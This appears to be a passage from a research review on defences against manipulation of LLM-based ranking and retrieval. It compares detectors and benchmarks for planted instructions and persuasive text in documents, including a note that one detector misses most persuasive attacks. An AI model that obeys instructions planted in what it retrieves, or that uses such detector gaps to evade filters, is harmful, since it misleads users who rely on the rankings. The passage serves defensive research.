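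Other studies measure detection. In the follow-up by Yin and colleagues, an existing detector called Prompt Guard caught most planted instructions without flagging any clean documents, but missed nearly all of the persuasive attacks. A version trained on examples of all the attacks detected every type. In realistic lists, where one document in ten was an attack, about 29% of the documents it flagged were clean. The researchers attribute this to the small share of attacks, but that share alone would predict about 20%, based on the results with equal numbers of attacked and clean documents. The detector therefore probably also flagged clean documents at a higher rate in the realistic lists. How much these false alarms would hurt ranking quality depends on whether the wrongly flagged documents are relevant.

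*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to detect persuasive text and moved flagged items to the bottom of the list. For attacks written as product reviews, the share of edited items in the top three fell from 66.7% to 3.6%. But 16.5% of these items had been in the top three before the attack, so the defence also removed some that had ranked there on their original text. That may be a fair penalty for manipulation, but it lowers ranking quality if those items are relevant. On a subset of queries, the defence pushed 0.6% of unmanipulated items out of the top three, compared with 4.0% to 4.5% for methods that paraphrase or shorten every item.

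*GEO-Bench* (2026) compares 15 ways of manipulating rankings. It sets each filter to the same false-positive rate and reports how many places the attacker still gains. This makes the filters easier to compare, but the places gained still measure the attacker's success.

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports both ASR and the changes in MRR and nDCG between defended and undefended systems. Its ASR is the share of queries for which the model follows a planted instruction. However, some of its ranking tests label the attacker's documents as relevant. In those tests, a higher nDCG means that the attacker's documents rank higher, so a successful defence should lower nDCG.
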